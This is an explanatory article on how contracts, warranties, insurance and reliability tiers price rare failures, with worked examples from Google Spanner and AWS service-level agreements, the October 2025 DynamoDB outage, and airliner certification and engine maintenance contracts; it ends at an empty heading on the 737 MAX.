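# Service-level agreements, paid reliability tiers and the pricing of rare AI failures

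## How contracts put a price on failure

A service-level agreement (SLA) is a contract term in which a seller promises a measured level of service and states the remedy if the service falls short. Most SLAs cover availability, the share of time or of requests in which a service responds, regardless of the quality of the response. Cloud customers can often pay for higher availability. Other industries also sell protection against rare failures. Airlines, for example, buy aircraft certified to very low failure rates. Business contracts for AI mostly follow the cloud pattern. The seller promises that the system will respond, but almost nothing about behavioral failure, meaning a harmful or wrong output or action from an AI system that is running normally.

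The tools for pricing AI failures come from contract law and economics, and most are decades older than AI products. They are hardest to apply to rare, costly failures, because the seller has few past cases to learn from and a single failure can cost the buyer more than years of fees.

### Who bears the loss

Suppose an online shop pays a cloud host $2,000 a month, or $24,000 a year. On a busy day, the host's database goes down for five hours. The shop loses $30,000 in its own sales and owes $20,000 in compensation to a merchant who sells through its site, for a total loss of $50,000. How much the shop gets back depends on the terms it signed.

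The usual remedy in a cloud SLA is a service credit, a discount on future bills. For the standard version of DynamoDB, a database from Amazon's cloud business AWS, the customer gets 10% back when monthly uptime falls below 99.99%, 25% when it falls below 99.0%, and 100% when it falls below 95.0%. Five hours of downtime in a 30-day month leaves uptime at 99.3%, so the shop would get $200 off a later bill.

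A warranty is a seller's promise that a product has stated qualities, with a remedy if it does not. Under New York's commercial code, in the New York State Senate's *Express Warranties by Affirmation, Promise, Description, Sample* (2014), a seller can create one without using the word, by stating a fact or making a promise that becomes part of the basis of the bargain. Opinion and praise do not count. "The finest database on the market" commits the host to nothing, while "restores itself from backup within ten minutes" commits it to something a court can check. (This part of the code governs goods. Service contracts largely follow general contract law, but their drafters use the same vocabulary.)

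With a warranty like that and no limit on the remedy, the shop could in principle claim the full $50,000, but sellers usually limit the remedy. Another section of the code, *Contractual Modification or Limitation of Remedy*, lets the parties restrict the buyer to repair or a refund. They can also exclude consequential damages, the knock-on losses such as missed sales, unless the exclusion is unconscionable. The code does not presume that it is unconscionable when the loss is commercial. Many contracts add a liability cap, which limits the total a party can owe, often to the fees paid in the past twelve months, or $24,000 here.

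The Supreme Court of California has defined an indemnity as an obligation to make good a loss that another party has incurred. In business contracts, an indemnity commonly covers losses from a stated kind of claim by outsiders. Such an indemnity would cover the merchant's $20,000 but not the shop's own lost sales.

Liquidated damages are a sum, fixed in advance, that a party owes when a stated failure occurs. At $8,000 an hour, the host would owe $40,000, and the shop would not have to prove any lost sales. New York's rule, in *Liquidation or Limitation of Damages; Deposits* (2014), requires the sum to be reasonable given the anticipated or actual harm and the difficulty of proving it, and makes an unreasonably large sum void as a penalty. A shop with $50,000 at stake therefore cannot enforce a $5 million fine meant to keep its host careful.

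Insurance adds a third party that pays for losses. California's insurance code, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California Statutes*, defines insurance as a contract to indemnify another against loss, damage or liability from "a contingent or unknown event". If the shop has a policy with a $5,000 deductible, the insurer pays $45,000 and the host may pay nothing.

| Term in force | Host pays | Insurer pays | Shop bears |
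|---|---|---|---|
| Service credit as the only remedy | $200 | – | $49,800 |
| Warranty, remedy unlimited | $50,000 | – | $0 |
| Warranty, with a cap of twelve months' fees | $24,000 | – | $26,000 |
| Indemnity for outsiders' claims | $20,000 | – | $30,000 |
| Liquidated damages of $8,000 an hour | $40,000 | – | $10,000 |
| Shop's own insurance, $5,000 deductible | – | $45,000 | $5,000, plus the premium |

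### What a nine is worth

Engineers and salespeople count availability in nines. A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes, and the downtime that each level allows follows directly.

| Availability | Downtime allowed in a 30-day month |
|---|---|
| 99% | 7.2 hours |
| 99.9% | 43.2 minutes |
| 99.99% | 4.32 minutes |
| 99.999% | 26 seconds |

Each extra nine of uptime removes 90% of the remaining downtime, so each saves fewer minutes than the last: about 39 a month for the fourth nine and about 4 for the fifth. These uptime percentages are thresholds for a remedy, not forecasts. The remedy also doesn't closely track the damage. On the DynamoDB schedule, five minutes of downtime and seven hours earn the same 10% credit.

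What should the shop pay for a lower failure rate? Suppose it faces a 1% chance each year of the $50,000 outage, and a better host offers 0.1%. Write *q*₀ for the old probability, *q*₁ for the new one and *L* for the loss. Then:

willingness to pay = (*q*₀ − *q*₁) × *L* + a premium for risk aversion

The first part is 0.009 × $50,000, or $450 a year. If the contract compensates the buyer by some amount *R*, then *L* − *R* replaces *L*, because the buyer bears only the uncompensated part of the loss.

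The premium depends on the size of the loss relative to the buyer's resources. Economists often model risk aversion with logarithmic utility, under which losing half of one's wealth hurts equally whether one starts rich or poor. A shop with $100,000 and these preferences would pay about $621 a year for the improvement, $171 more than the expected saving. If the outage would instead cost $90,000, nearly wiping the shop out, the expected saving is $810 and the shop would pay about $2,030. A large company that could easily absorb the same loss would pay little more than $810. A vulnerable buyer therefore pays mostly for protection from ruin, and an average failure rate is a poor guide to that protection.

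Cutting the failure rate further, from 0.1% to 0.01%, saves the original shop $45 a year in expected losses. That is a tenth of what the previous step saved, and there is no reason to expect the engineering to cost a tenth as much.

### What a cap does to the seller

Suppose the host can make the same improvement, cutting the chance of the outage from 1% to 0.1%, for $300 per customer per year. The work is worth doing because it prevents $450 of expected loss. If the host owes the full $50,000 after a failure, it saves $450 in expected payouts and does the work. If its liability is capped at $24,000, it saves $216, and the payouts alone no longer justify the expense. If it owes only a $200 service credit, it saves $1.80.

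Sellers have reasons to take care besides payouts. If the shop could see the true failure rates, it would pay at least $450 more for the safer service, and the host would do the work even with no remedy in the contract. The cap does harm when buyers cannot see the failure rate or misjudge the loss. In *Products Liability, Consumer Misperceptions, and Market Power*, Polinsky and Rogerson (1982) modeled buyers who underestimate their losses. They found that producers choose the best accident probability under strict liability, where they pay whether or not they were careless, but not when they face no liability. When producers have market power, however, they found that strict liability leaves output too low, and a rule that makes producers pay only for carelessness can be better overall.

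Sellers also have a legitimate reason to cap compensation. The host charges the same $2,000 to a shop that would lose $50,000 from a failure and to one that would lose $5 million, and it usually cannot tell them apart. If sellers compensated everyone in full but charged a uniform price, customers with less to lose would subsidize those with more. A seller could avoid this by having customers declare what a failure would cost them and charging accordingly, and economists have worked out how to do that for electricity.

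### Paying for a place in the queue

A crude way to handle a power shortage is to black out neighborhoods more or less at random, which cuts off dialysis machines as readily as tumble dryers. In *Priority Service*, Chao and Wilson (1987) proposed a menu of contracts instead. Each customer pays for a chosen level of reliability, and in a shortage the utility serves customers in order of the priority they chose.

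Gérard and Papavasiliou (2021), in *The role of service charges in the application of priority service pricing*, restate the customer's problem compactly. Each option has a reliability *r* (the probability of getting power), a priority charge *p* that the customer pays regardless, and a service charge *s* that the customer pays only when power flows. A customer who values a unit of power at *v* picks the option with the largest

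*r* × (*v* − *s*) − *p*

One color scheme for selling electricity has three tiers: cheap green power that the utility can interrupt often, orange power that it interrupts only in emergencies, and expensive red power that it does not interrupt. In an invented example with no service charge, green is 90% reliable and costs $10, orange is 99% reliable and costs $19, and red is 100% reliable and costs $24. Moving from green to orange buys nine percentage points of reliability for $9, which pays only if the power is worth more than $100 to the customer. Moving from orange to red buys one point for $5, which pays only above $500. So a customer puts a $40 use on green, a $200 use on orange and a $1,000 use on red, and the utility doesn't have to ask what each use is worth.

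According to Chao and Wilson, a few priority classes capture most of the efficiency gain, and the utility can also learn from customers' choices what extra capacity would be worth. If the utility refunds its excess revenue equally, the scheme leaves nobody worse off than random rationing would. *Gainers and Losers in Priority Services*, a 2023 article in the *Journal of Political Economy*, shows why the refund matters. It found that priority service under a monopoly often lowers consumer surplus and can even leave every customer worse off, because the monopolist collects more in revenue than the better ordering adds in value.

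Chao and Wilson noted that a utility can also run this scheme as insurance. *On the Design of an Insurance Mechanism for Reliability Differentiation in Electricity* (Billimoria, Fele and colleagues, 2021) develops that idea into a full market design. Customers pay a premium and name the compensation they want per megawatt-hour of interruption. In a shortage, the system operator first cuts off the customers who named the lowest compensation. A central insurer pays the compensation, so it gains from preventing blackouts and can pay generators to stand ready whenever that costs less than the claims it avoids.

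The insurer must also be able to survive rare, extreme losses. It sets premiums above expected claims and holds reserves sized to its average loss in the worst outcomes, those beyond a chosen confidence level. Billimoria and colleagues cite the example of European insurance rules, which set that level at 99.5%. A buyer therefore pays for both the expected loss and the capital held to cover extreme losses.

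Only part of the scheme carries over to software. Buyers who know how much a failure would harm them will still reveal it if they choose from a menu where each step up in protection has a price. But in a power shortage, more reliable service for one customer means less for another, so prices can determine who is served first. A bug that corrupts a database involves no such tradeoff, and customers can't avoid it by paying for higher priority.

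### Warranties as signals

A menu of reliability tiers works only if buyers believe its figures, and a seller that knows its product is poor has a reason to exaggerate them. A warranty can help because it costs a bad seller more than a good one. If a host promises to pay $50,000 after an outage, its expected cost is $50 a year at a 0.1% annual failure rate and $500 a year at a 1% rate.

Michael Spence built a model on this difference in *Consumer Misperceptions, Product Failure, and Producer Liability* (1977). In his model, many sellers compete and the better ones offer larger warranties, so buyers who know how warranties relate to quality can infer quality from the warranty. Grossman considered a harder case in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), where there is only one seller and buyers have no experience with it.

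Suppose a seller of boxed apples may withhold the number in a box but may not lie about it, because anyone can count the apples after the sale. If the label says "at least six", a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven. If the label gives no number, the buyer concludes that the box is empty. Because buyers assume the worst that fits the seller's statement, the seller does best by disclosing everything.

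Often nobody can check quality itself at a reasonable cost, but anyone can see whether a car broke down. Grossman showed that a warranty against breakdown can then reveal quality as disclosure would. A full warranty pays the buyer the whole difference in value between a working product and a failed one, so the buyer is indifferent to the failure rate. If a host instead covers only $25,000 of the $50,000 loss and takes $100 a year off the price, a reliable host saves $25 in expected payouts, less than the discount, while an unreliable host saves $250. Only the unreliable host gains from the offer, and a buyer who works this out will refuse it, because a $100 discount does not cover $250 of expected loss. In equilibrium, even a monopolist with a poor product offers full cover.

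Grossman's assumptions probably don't hold for service-level agreements, so a 10% service credit need not be an admission of poor quality, even though his model, taken literally, implies that it is. He assumed that the seller alone determines the chance of breakdown, but a shop can lower its own risk by keeping a second copy of its database elsewhere, and full cover would remove its reason to do so. He also assumed that the seller knows what failure costs the buyer, and that it has so many customers that its payouts average out. Payouts don't average out when one cause, such as a flaw in shared software, affects many customers at once. In *Warranties as Signals of Product Quality*, Golding added that some buyers never claim. The fewer who do, the less it costs a bad seller to offer the same warranty as a good one.

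Reputation can fill part of the gap. Klein and Leffler (1981) argue in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* that a seller keeps quality up because it would otherwise lose profitable repeat business. But customers have to notice bad quality before they can leave over it, and when a failure affects one customer in a thousand each year, the other 999 see no sign of it that year.

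### Four conditions for a price

These models and legal rules leave four conditions to test in any market where someone might sell protection against a rare failure.

1. The parties can define the failure before they sign. "Uptime below 99.9%" passes. Grossman's own counterexample is a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, since nobody has settled what "best" means.
2. They can observe it afterwards, in a way that a court or another outsider could confirm. A promise that a product will make the buyer happy fails here even if both sides understand it perfectly well.
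3. They can trace it to a party. If the shop's own careless settings could have caused the outage, the host will either refuse to cover it or charge for the shop's carelessness too.
4. That party pays for it, in an amount that bears some relation to the loss and from funds that will still exist after a bad year. The shop's outage met the other three conditions, and under the service credit the host still paid $200 of $50,000.

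## Google Spanner: what a fifth nine of uptime costs and pays

Spanner is a database that Google rents out through its cloud business. Google promises 99.99% uptime each month to customers who run it in one region, a group of data centers in a place such as Iowa, and 99.999% to customers who spread it over two or more regions. Google publishes its prices and contract terms, so a buyer can work out what the fifth nine costs and what Google owes if it misses the target.

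### Where the extra nine comes from

Spanner keeps several copies, or replicas, of each database and accepts a change only when a majority of the voting replicas agree. Google Cloud's *Instance configurations* describes a single-region layout in which three replicas sit in separate zones and any two can approve a change. The database therefore stays available if one zone fails, but not if the whole region does.

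A multi-region database has five voting replicas, two in each of two regions and one in a third. Three votes make a majority, so the database still has enough if it loses any one region. Writes are slightly slower because each one has to wait for an answer from another region. Google therefore usually places the voting regions less than a thousand miles apart, but at least a few hundred, so that one disaster is unlikely to hit two of them.

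The distance between replicas matters more than their number, as an example with invented figures illustrates. Suppose each zone is down 0.1% of the time, independently of the others, and each region also fails as a whole 0.005% of the time. A single-region database then loses two zones at once for about 8 seconds a month and loses its whole region for about 130 seconds. More replicas in the same region could remove only the 8 seconds. Five replicas across three regions bring the total below one second. This assumes that regions fail independently, which would not hold for a bug in software that all the replicas share.

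Google also offers 99.999% on a two-region layout. Each region has three replicas, and two in each must approve every write, so losing a region stops all writes until someone switches the database over to the surviving one. A customer who is monitoring the database can usually complete the switch within a minute of starting it, while Google's automatic switch can take up to 45 minutes. Since 99.999% allows only 26 seconds of downtime a month, meeting that target depends mostly on region failures being rare.

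### What the fifth nine costs

Google charges for Spanner's computing capacity by the node, and a node's price depends on how many replicas it has. Google Cloud's *Spanner pricing* lists the top edition, Enterprise Plus, at $0.57 per replica per hour at Iowa rates. A node with three replicas in Iowa therefore costs $1.71 an hour. At the same rate, a node with five replicas spread over Iowa, South Carolina and Oklahoma costs $2.85, or 67% more.

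That comparison holds the edition fixed, but a buyer who only wants uptime can start with the cheaper, basic Standard edition. According to Google Cloud's *Spanner editions overview*, Standard comes with a 99.99% uptime promise, while 99.999% is available only in Enterprise Plus, so a buyer who wants the fifth nine has to take that edition's other features too.

| Five nodes for a month (730 hours) | Uptime promise | Compute cost |
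|---|---|---|
| Standard, one region | 99.99% | $3,285 |
| Enterprise Plus, one region | 99.99% | $6,242 |
| Enterprise Plus, three regions | 99.999% | $10,403 |

GitLab, a company that hosts software code, priced a database of this size for a service that directs its users' requests. The design document *Cloud Spanner Region Configuration for Topology Service* (a_richter, 2025) estimated the full bill for the three-region layout at $12,591 a month. That includes a terabyte of storage and $888 for copying data between regions. Copying within a region is free. GitLab chose a similar layout at $13,027 a month because that layout had the least delay between its main regions.

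Within the same edition, the fifth nine costs about $5,000 a month for compute and copying. If Spanner ran exactly at its promised levels, the customer would avoid 3.9 minutes of downtime a month, at roughly $1,300 a minute. Region-wide failures are probably rarer and longer than that. One three-hour failure every four years would average about the same downtime, and the customer would pay about $240,000 over those four years to avoid it. Paying makes sense for a company that would lose $1 million in those three hours, but not for one that would lose $60,000, unless it wants the second region for other reasons, such as faster reads for distant users.

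### What Google pays when it misses

Google Cloud's *Cloud Spanner Service Level Agreement (SLA)* defines downtime as at least five consecutive minutes in which more than 5% of requests fail, with at least 60 requests in each minute. Shorter interruptions, such as the one-minute switch between regions, do not count.

The shortest outage that counts, at five minutes, brings uptime in a 30-day month down to 99.988%. That already breaches both promises, since 99.99% allows only 4.32 minutes. An outage therefore cannot breach the 99.999% promise without breaching the 99.99% promise too, and either breach earns the same 10% credit. (Mexico and Stockholm are exceptions. Google promises only 99.95% for a single region there, which allows 21.6 minutes.)

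The fifth nine adds almost nothing to the remedy. A customer who moves from one region to three within Enterprise Plus pays $4,161 more a month for compute. In a month with a three-hour outage, that customer gets back 10% of the larger bill, which is $416 more than before, and the rest of the increase pays for the architecture.

The five-minute rule and the 5% threshold also leave out a lot of bad service. If a customer sends 1,000 requests a second and 1% of them fail all month, about 26 million requests fail, but measured uptime is 100%. A database that failed completely for four minutes every hour would be down for 48 hours a month and would also have 100% measured uptime. Google counts only certain server error codes, so slow answers and answers with the wrong data are not errors. Uptime Institute (2025), which advises data center operators, points out that cloud SLAs in general offer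 nothing for poor performance or security breaches.

Some tolerance makes sense because well-built software retries failed requests, but Amazon does without a threshold for its rival database, DynamoDB. Under AWS's *Amazon DynamoDB Service Level Agreement* (2025), Amazon calculates the percentage of requests that succeed in each five-minute interval and averages the results over the month. A steady 1% error rate gives 99.0% uptime and earns the customer a 10% credit. The fifth nine also makes more difference for DynamoDB than for Spanner. If a customer's traffic is even, one minute of total failure in a month gives about 99.998% uptime, which breaches DynamoDB's 99.999% promise but not its 99.99% one.

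To compare Google's credits with a customer's losses, we can use GitLab's estimated bill of $12,591 and assume, for illustration, that the customer loses $20,000 for every hour the database is down.

| Outage in a 30-day month | Measured uptime | Credit | Loss | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 99.988% | $1,259 | $1,667 | 76% |
| 3 hours | 99.58% | $1,259 | $60,000 | 2.1% |
| 12 hours | 98.33% | $3,148 | $240,000 | 1.3% |
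| 48 hours | 93.33% | $6,295 | $960,000 | 0.7% |

The credit covers almost all of the loss from the shortest outage but very little of the loss from the long ones. It also stops growing once uptime falls below 95%, because Google caps credits at 50% of the month's bill for the service.

The customer forfeits the credit unless they request it within 30 days of becoming eligible. A customer who leaves after a bad outage may have no later bill to apply it to. Google owes nothing for errors caused by factors outside its reasonable control, by the customer's own or third-party software or hardware, or by usage quotas. The credit is the customer's "sole and exclusive remedy" for missed uptime, so after the three-hour outage the customer cannot ordinarily claim the other $58,741 as damages.

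### Amazon's version for servers

AWS's *Amazon Compute Service Level Agreement* (2022) covers EC2, Amazon's virtual server rental service. AWS promises 99.5% uptime for a single server, which allows 3.6 hours of downtime in a 30-day month. It promises 99.99% for a group of servers spread across at least two zones. The customer pays for the higher uptime by renting servers in more than one zone.

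The group counts as down only when all of the customer's running servers in those zones lose external connectivity at the same time. If 99 of 100 servers drop off the network, the group still counts as available. It also counts as available if its servers can be reached but cannot do useful work. Bloomberg Law's *After a Cloud Outage, Contracts (and Facts) Matter* raised a related problem with an earlier AWS incident. Amazon had suggested that customers log in through a different region, and if that worked, Amazon could argue that the service had been available throughout.

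| | Spanner | DynamoDB | EC2, server group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest uptime promise | 99.999% | 99.999% | 99.99% |
| What counts against uptime | Over 5% of requests fail for five minutes running | Any request that returns one of two error codes | Every server loses its connection at once |
| Credit for a steady 1% of failed requests | None | 10% | None |
| Largest credit | 50% of the month's bill | 100% | 100% |
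| Deadline for a claim | 30 days | End of the second billing cycle after the incident | End of the second billing cycle after the incident |

Amazon is more generous at the top of the scale. It also automatically waives the charge for any hour in which a single server is down for more than six minutes. For anything else, the customer must file a claim with logs documenting the outage. Its sole-remedy clause is broader than Google's because it covers any "non-performance, or other failure" to provide EC2.

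Most applications depend on several services, each with its own SLA. AWS's database blog gives the example of an application built on DynamoDB at 99.99% and two other services at 99.95% each. The combined availability is the product of the three, 99.89%, which allows about 47 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. The application could be down that long without any of the services breaching its SLA, and the customer would get no credit.

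### The outage of October 2025

On the night of October 19, 2025, DynamoDB failed in Amazon's Northern Virginia region, one of the most heavily used cloud regions in the world. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* dates the whole disruption from 11:48 p.m. Pacific time to 2:20 p.m. the next day, about 14 and a half hours. DynamoDB itself was down for the first 2 hours and 52 minutes.

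The cause was a timing bug in the software that keeps DynamoDB's network addresses up to date. Amazon ran independent copies of this program in three zones, which protected against the loss of a zone but not against a bad interaction between two healthy copies. One copy fell behind and replaced a new set of addresses with an old one. Another copy was clearing out old sets at that moment and deleted the one that had just been put in use. DynamoDB's main address in the region then pointed nowhere, and engineers had to repair it by hand.

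Some other Amazon services that depend on DynamoDB took much longer to recover. Customers had trouble starting new servers until the following afternoon, though Amazon reports that servers already running stayed healthy.

The credits for all this were small. An outage of 172 minutes puts DynamoDB's uptime for October at about 99.61%, which corresponds to a credit of 10% of the month's DynamoDB bill in that region. If the database had stayed down for the full 14 and a half hours, the credit would have been 25%. Some customers may not have qualified even for the 10%, because Amazon counts a failure only when a request returns one of two error codes, and it treats any interval without requests as 100% available. A customer whose software could not find DynamoDB's address may never have reached a server that could return a code. Amazon can still grant a credit at its discretion.

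EC2 customers had a weaker claim because, under the SLA, their running servers counted as available if they stayed connected, even if customers could not add more servers for the morning rush.

Parametrix's *AWS us-east-1 Outage* (2025) estimated that US companies lost $500 million to $650 million. Parametrix sells insurance against such outages, so it has some incentive to estimate high. CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, estimated insurance losses of $38 million to $581 million, most likely toward the low end, and counted nearly 70,000 affected organizations. Built In's *AWS Went Down — and Took the Internet With It*, among others, gave a figure of "hundreds of billions", which is hundreds of times larger than either estimate. Credits of 10% would cover even $500 million only if the affected customers had spent $5 billion on DynamoDB in that region in October, which is not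 plausible. CyberCube expected Amazon to reimburse customers beyond what its contracts required, to avoid lawsuits.

Customers who had paid to replicate their tables in other regions could keep using those copies throughout, although updates to and from Virginia lagged. Only replicated tables like these can qualify for DynamoDB's 99.999% promise, and the working copies were worth far more to their owners than any credit. But regions were less independent than in the simple model. Some customers of Redshift, Amazon's data warehouse, could not run queries in any region for about an hour and a half, because signing in depended on a system in Virginia.

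Insurance covered only part of the gap. Most cyber policies start to pay after 8 to 12 hours, according to Parametrix. Parametrix sells parametric cover, which pays when a measured value crosses an agreed threshold, and its *AWS Outage* (2025) reports that it had paid claims by December 1. But its policies for this region typically have a waiting period of three hours or more, according to CIR Magazine's *AWS outage could cost US businesses up to £560m*. DynamoDB came back after 2 hours and 52 minutes, so a customer that lost only the database could have fallen eight minutes short of a three-hour waiting period.

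### The case for small credits

Full compensation at a standard price would make customers with little at stake subsidize those with a lot. It would also give customers less reason to pay for copies in other regions, which protected those who had them in October. These are good reasons not to promise full compensation to everyone, but they don't explain why customers can't pay extra for more cover, as they can when sending a parcel.

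Defenders can also say that credits were meant to penalize the provider, not to compensate customers. Uptime Institute's *Cloud SLAs punish, not compensate* (2022) describes them this way, and Govil (2019), in *Cloud Spanner amps up SLA, adds CSV support, and sharpens monitoring details*, wrote that Google offers SLAs to "put money on the table". But a 10% credit for one month is less than 1% of a customer's annual bill, and Google pays only customers who claim it. The credit also stays flat for the first seven hours, so it gives the provider no reason to hurry during that time.

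Providers' main incentive to keep their services reliable must therefore be their reputation, which does seem to matter a good deal. After the October outage, Amazon switched off the faulty address software worldwide and published a long account of what went wrong, though its SLAs required neither.

S3, Amazon's file storage service, provides better evidence. AWS's *Data protection in Amazon S3* describes S3's standard storage as "designed to provide" 99.999999999% durability over a year. Durability, unlike availability, is the chance that a stored file survives. At eleven nines, a customer who stores 10 million files should expect to lose one about every 10,000 years.

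S3's eleven nines of durability are a design target, not a contractual promise. The credits in AWS's *Amazon S3 Service Level Agreement* depend on monthly uptime. The newsletter Last Week in AWS says that Amazon offers no formal SLA for durability and that customers will not get one by negotiating. It adds that the same target applies to a cheaper storage class that keeps all its copies in one zone and would lose them if that zone were destroyed, so the eleven nines cannot cover every way of losing a file. Still, the newsletter says it knows of no reliable reports of S3 losing data, so Amazon has apparently kept such losses very rare without owing customers compensation for them.

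Reputation gives providers a reason to prevent these failures because they would make the news. Thousands of companies noticed the October outage within minutes, and a large loss of files from S3 would be a scandal. A 1% error rate that affects a single Spanner customer would not make the news, and the customer would get no service credit for it. Customers who notice a problem may also find it hard to leave, since moving a large system to another provider is slow and expensive.

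Buyers can try to negotiate. After the outage, the law firm Nixon Peabody urged customers in *Conducting a health check on cloud based supplier agreements* (2025) to make sure that credits are not their only remedy. Large customers may manage this. Coyer and Alafriz (2025) reported in *AWS Outage Shows Vendor Dependency Risks* that smaller firms have little power to get better terms from a provider like Amazon. Smaller firms therefore mostly have to choose between paying for a second region and bearing the loss themselves.

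## Airliners: certified failure rates and engines paid for by the hour

Cloud customers can choose how much reliability to buy, but airlines cannot accept a greater risk of a system failure bringing down an aircraft in return for a lower price, because the law sets the safety standard. Airlines do negotiate over punctuality and engine upkeep, and they choose some of the cockpit equipment.

### Where one in a billion comes from

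The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies airliner designs in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does so in Europe. Both require more harmful failures to be rarer. The limits below come from the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guide for manufacturers. They apply to "failure conditions", such as a total loss of hydraulic power, which can result from one fault or several together.

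| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

The last figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused 10% of them. They concluded that systems should cause less than one severe accident per 10 million hours. Adding up every hazard on an aircraft to check that total proved impractical. The regulators therefore assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each one an equal share:

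10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The FAA adopted this approach in 1982. *AMJ 25.1309*, the guidance European regulators used before EASA existed, starts from the same accident rate and the same 10%. The aviation training firm Sassofia (2024) notes in its restatement of EASA's guidance that the figure of 100 was arbitrary. Nobody derived the target from what airlines or passengers would pay for safety. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, EASA plans to apply the same limit to electric air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas.

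The limit applies to each failure condition separately, so it is less strict than it sounds. A fleet of 5,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, would fly 375 million hours in total. Over that time, a failure condition exactly at the limit would have about a 31% chance of happening at least once, and a hundred such conditions would cause about 37 accidents. The FAA says its figures are not accident-rate goals. It has kept them because aircraft designed under the whole set of rules have been acceptably safe in service.

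### Arguing for a number nobody can measure

One aircraft would have to fly for more than 100,000 years to log a billion hours, so test flights cannot confirm the figure. The manufacturer has to persuade the regulator with an analysis of the design.

Engineers first list each system's functions and ask how the aircraft would be affected if each function stopped working or worked wrongly. The more severe the effect, the more evidence the regulator requires. A catastrophic condition must occur less than once per billion flight hours on average, and no single failure may cause it, however unlikely that failure is.

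Manufacturers usually meet both requirements with redundancy. They check the result with a fault tree, a diagram that starts from the disaster and works down to the combinations of part failures that could cause it. Suppose a vital function has a main channel and a backup, and each fails once per 100,000 flight hours. If the failures are independent and both channels work at the start of a one-hour flight, the chance of losing both is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵, or one in 10 billion, which is a tenth of the limit.

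A shared part can ruin this result. If both channels take their data from one sensor, and the sensor gives dangerously false readings once per 10 million hours, the disaster becomes 100 times as likely as allowed. The design also breaks the rule against single failures. The FAA treats any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent.

Hidden faults also raise the chance of losing both channels. If the backup can fail unnoticed and mechanics check it every 1,000 hours, there is on average a 0.5% chance that it has already failed when the main channel fails. Losing both is then 50 times too likely. The manufacturer could fix this with a check every 20 hours or a warning to the crew when the backup fails.

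This arithmetic suits parts that fail at known rates. Software fails because of mistakes in its requirements, design or code, and a complex system has too many possible states to test them all. The FAA therefore accepts "development assurance", a planned process for finding and correcting such mistakes that is more rigorous for functions whose failure would be more dangerous. At the strictest level of DO-178, the industry's software standard, tests must show that each condition in a decision in the code can change the outcome on its own. The process produces evidence that the work was done carefully, but it doesn't produce a failure rate.

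The analysis does not assign pilots a failure rate either, because the FAA considers it infeasible to estimate one. The manufacturer may assume that pilots will respond correctly to a warning if it is recognizable and the response does not overload the crew.

### Guarantees that aircraft will leave on time

Airlines care every day about dispatch reliability, usually defined as the share of scheduled departures that are not cancelled or delayed by more than 15 minutes for technical reasons. Aircraft manufacturers sometimes guarantee a level of dispatch reliability in the purchase agreement. The terms are generally confidential, but the remedies can include engineering help and credits toward spare parts.

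Suppose an airline has 40 aircraft that each make five flights a day, for 73,000 departures a year. Technical faults disrupt 365 of those departures at 99.5% dispatch reliability and 730 at 99.0%. If each disruption costs $15,000, the half-point drop costs the airline about $5.5 million a year. Both sides can see the shortfall in the airline's records within months, so they can base a contract on it.

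Dispatch reliability resembles uptime in a cloud SLA. It measures whether aircraft leave on time, and an aircraft with a dangerous fault can still do so. A broken warning light can even improve the figure by hiding a fault that would have delayed the departure.

### Engines paid for by the hour

Airlines can also transfer the cost of engine repairs to the manufacturer. Rolls-Royce, the British engine maker, has maintained airlines' engines for a fee per flying hour since it took over a 1960s scheme called Power by the Hour.

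Suppose an overhaul costs the engine maker $6 million and the airline pays the maker $400 for each hour the engine flies. If the engine runs for 20,000 hours before its overhaul, the maker collects $8 million and comes out $2 million ahead. If a defect forces the engine into the shop after 10,000 hours, the maker collects only $4 million and loses $2 million. If the airline paid for each overhaul instead, the same defect would bring the maker extra business.

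Rolls-Royce's accounts reflect this incentive. Its *2025 Full Year Results* (2026) reports that the balance on its long-term service agreements for airliner engines grew by £0.6 billion, helped by 8% more flying hours and a better hourly rate. More shop visits and higher supply chain costs offset part of the gain. According to its *2025 Annual Report*, the company aims to increase "time on wing", the running time between engine removals, by more than 100% and has delivered more than half of that improvement.

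An hourly contract does not automatically cover the revenue an airline loses while its aircraft waits for an engine. That loss can be much larger than the repair bill, as Pratt & Whitney's customers discovered. In 2023 Pratt & Whitney's parent company, RTX, announced that some parts of its geared turbofan engines, which power many Airbus A320neo jets, could crack because of contamination in the powdered metal used to make them. According to AirInsight, the same contamination had caused an older engine model to fail in March 2020, throwing parts out through its casing. Regulators ordered inspections, and airlines had to park aircraft while their engines waited for a place in the shop.

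In September 2023, RTX expected 600 to 700 additional shop visits at a gross cost of $6 billion to $7 billion. That is about $10 million per additional visit, which covers compensation for idle aircraft as well as repairs. RTX pays about half of the total, and its partners in the engine program pay the rest.

The problem has lasted for years. The Air Current (2026) reported in the spring that hundreds of aircraft were still waiting for inspections and counted 72 operators of the affected engine model. The Hartford Business Journal reported that RTX expected to pay airlines about $700 million in compensation in 2026. Spirit Airlines, a struggling American discount carrier, has reached more than one compensation agreement with Pratt & Whitney, according to FlightGlobal. Under a 2024 deal, Spirit expected $150 million to $200 million in credits for that year's grounded jets.

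These payments are far closer to the airlines' losses than a 10% cloud credit would be. They are also a test of correlated loss, in which one cause harms many customers at once. RTX could pay because it is very large, with revenue of $24.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *RTX Beats Q3 2026 EPS by 27%* (2026). An engine maker also takes on some risk from its customers. Pratt & Whitney recorded a $363 million charge in the same quarter over a customer's bankruptcy.

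But RTX is paying for lost flying time. Regulators required the inspections to prevent a crash, and the airlines claimed for the resulting wait.

### What airlines bought on the 737 MAX

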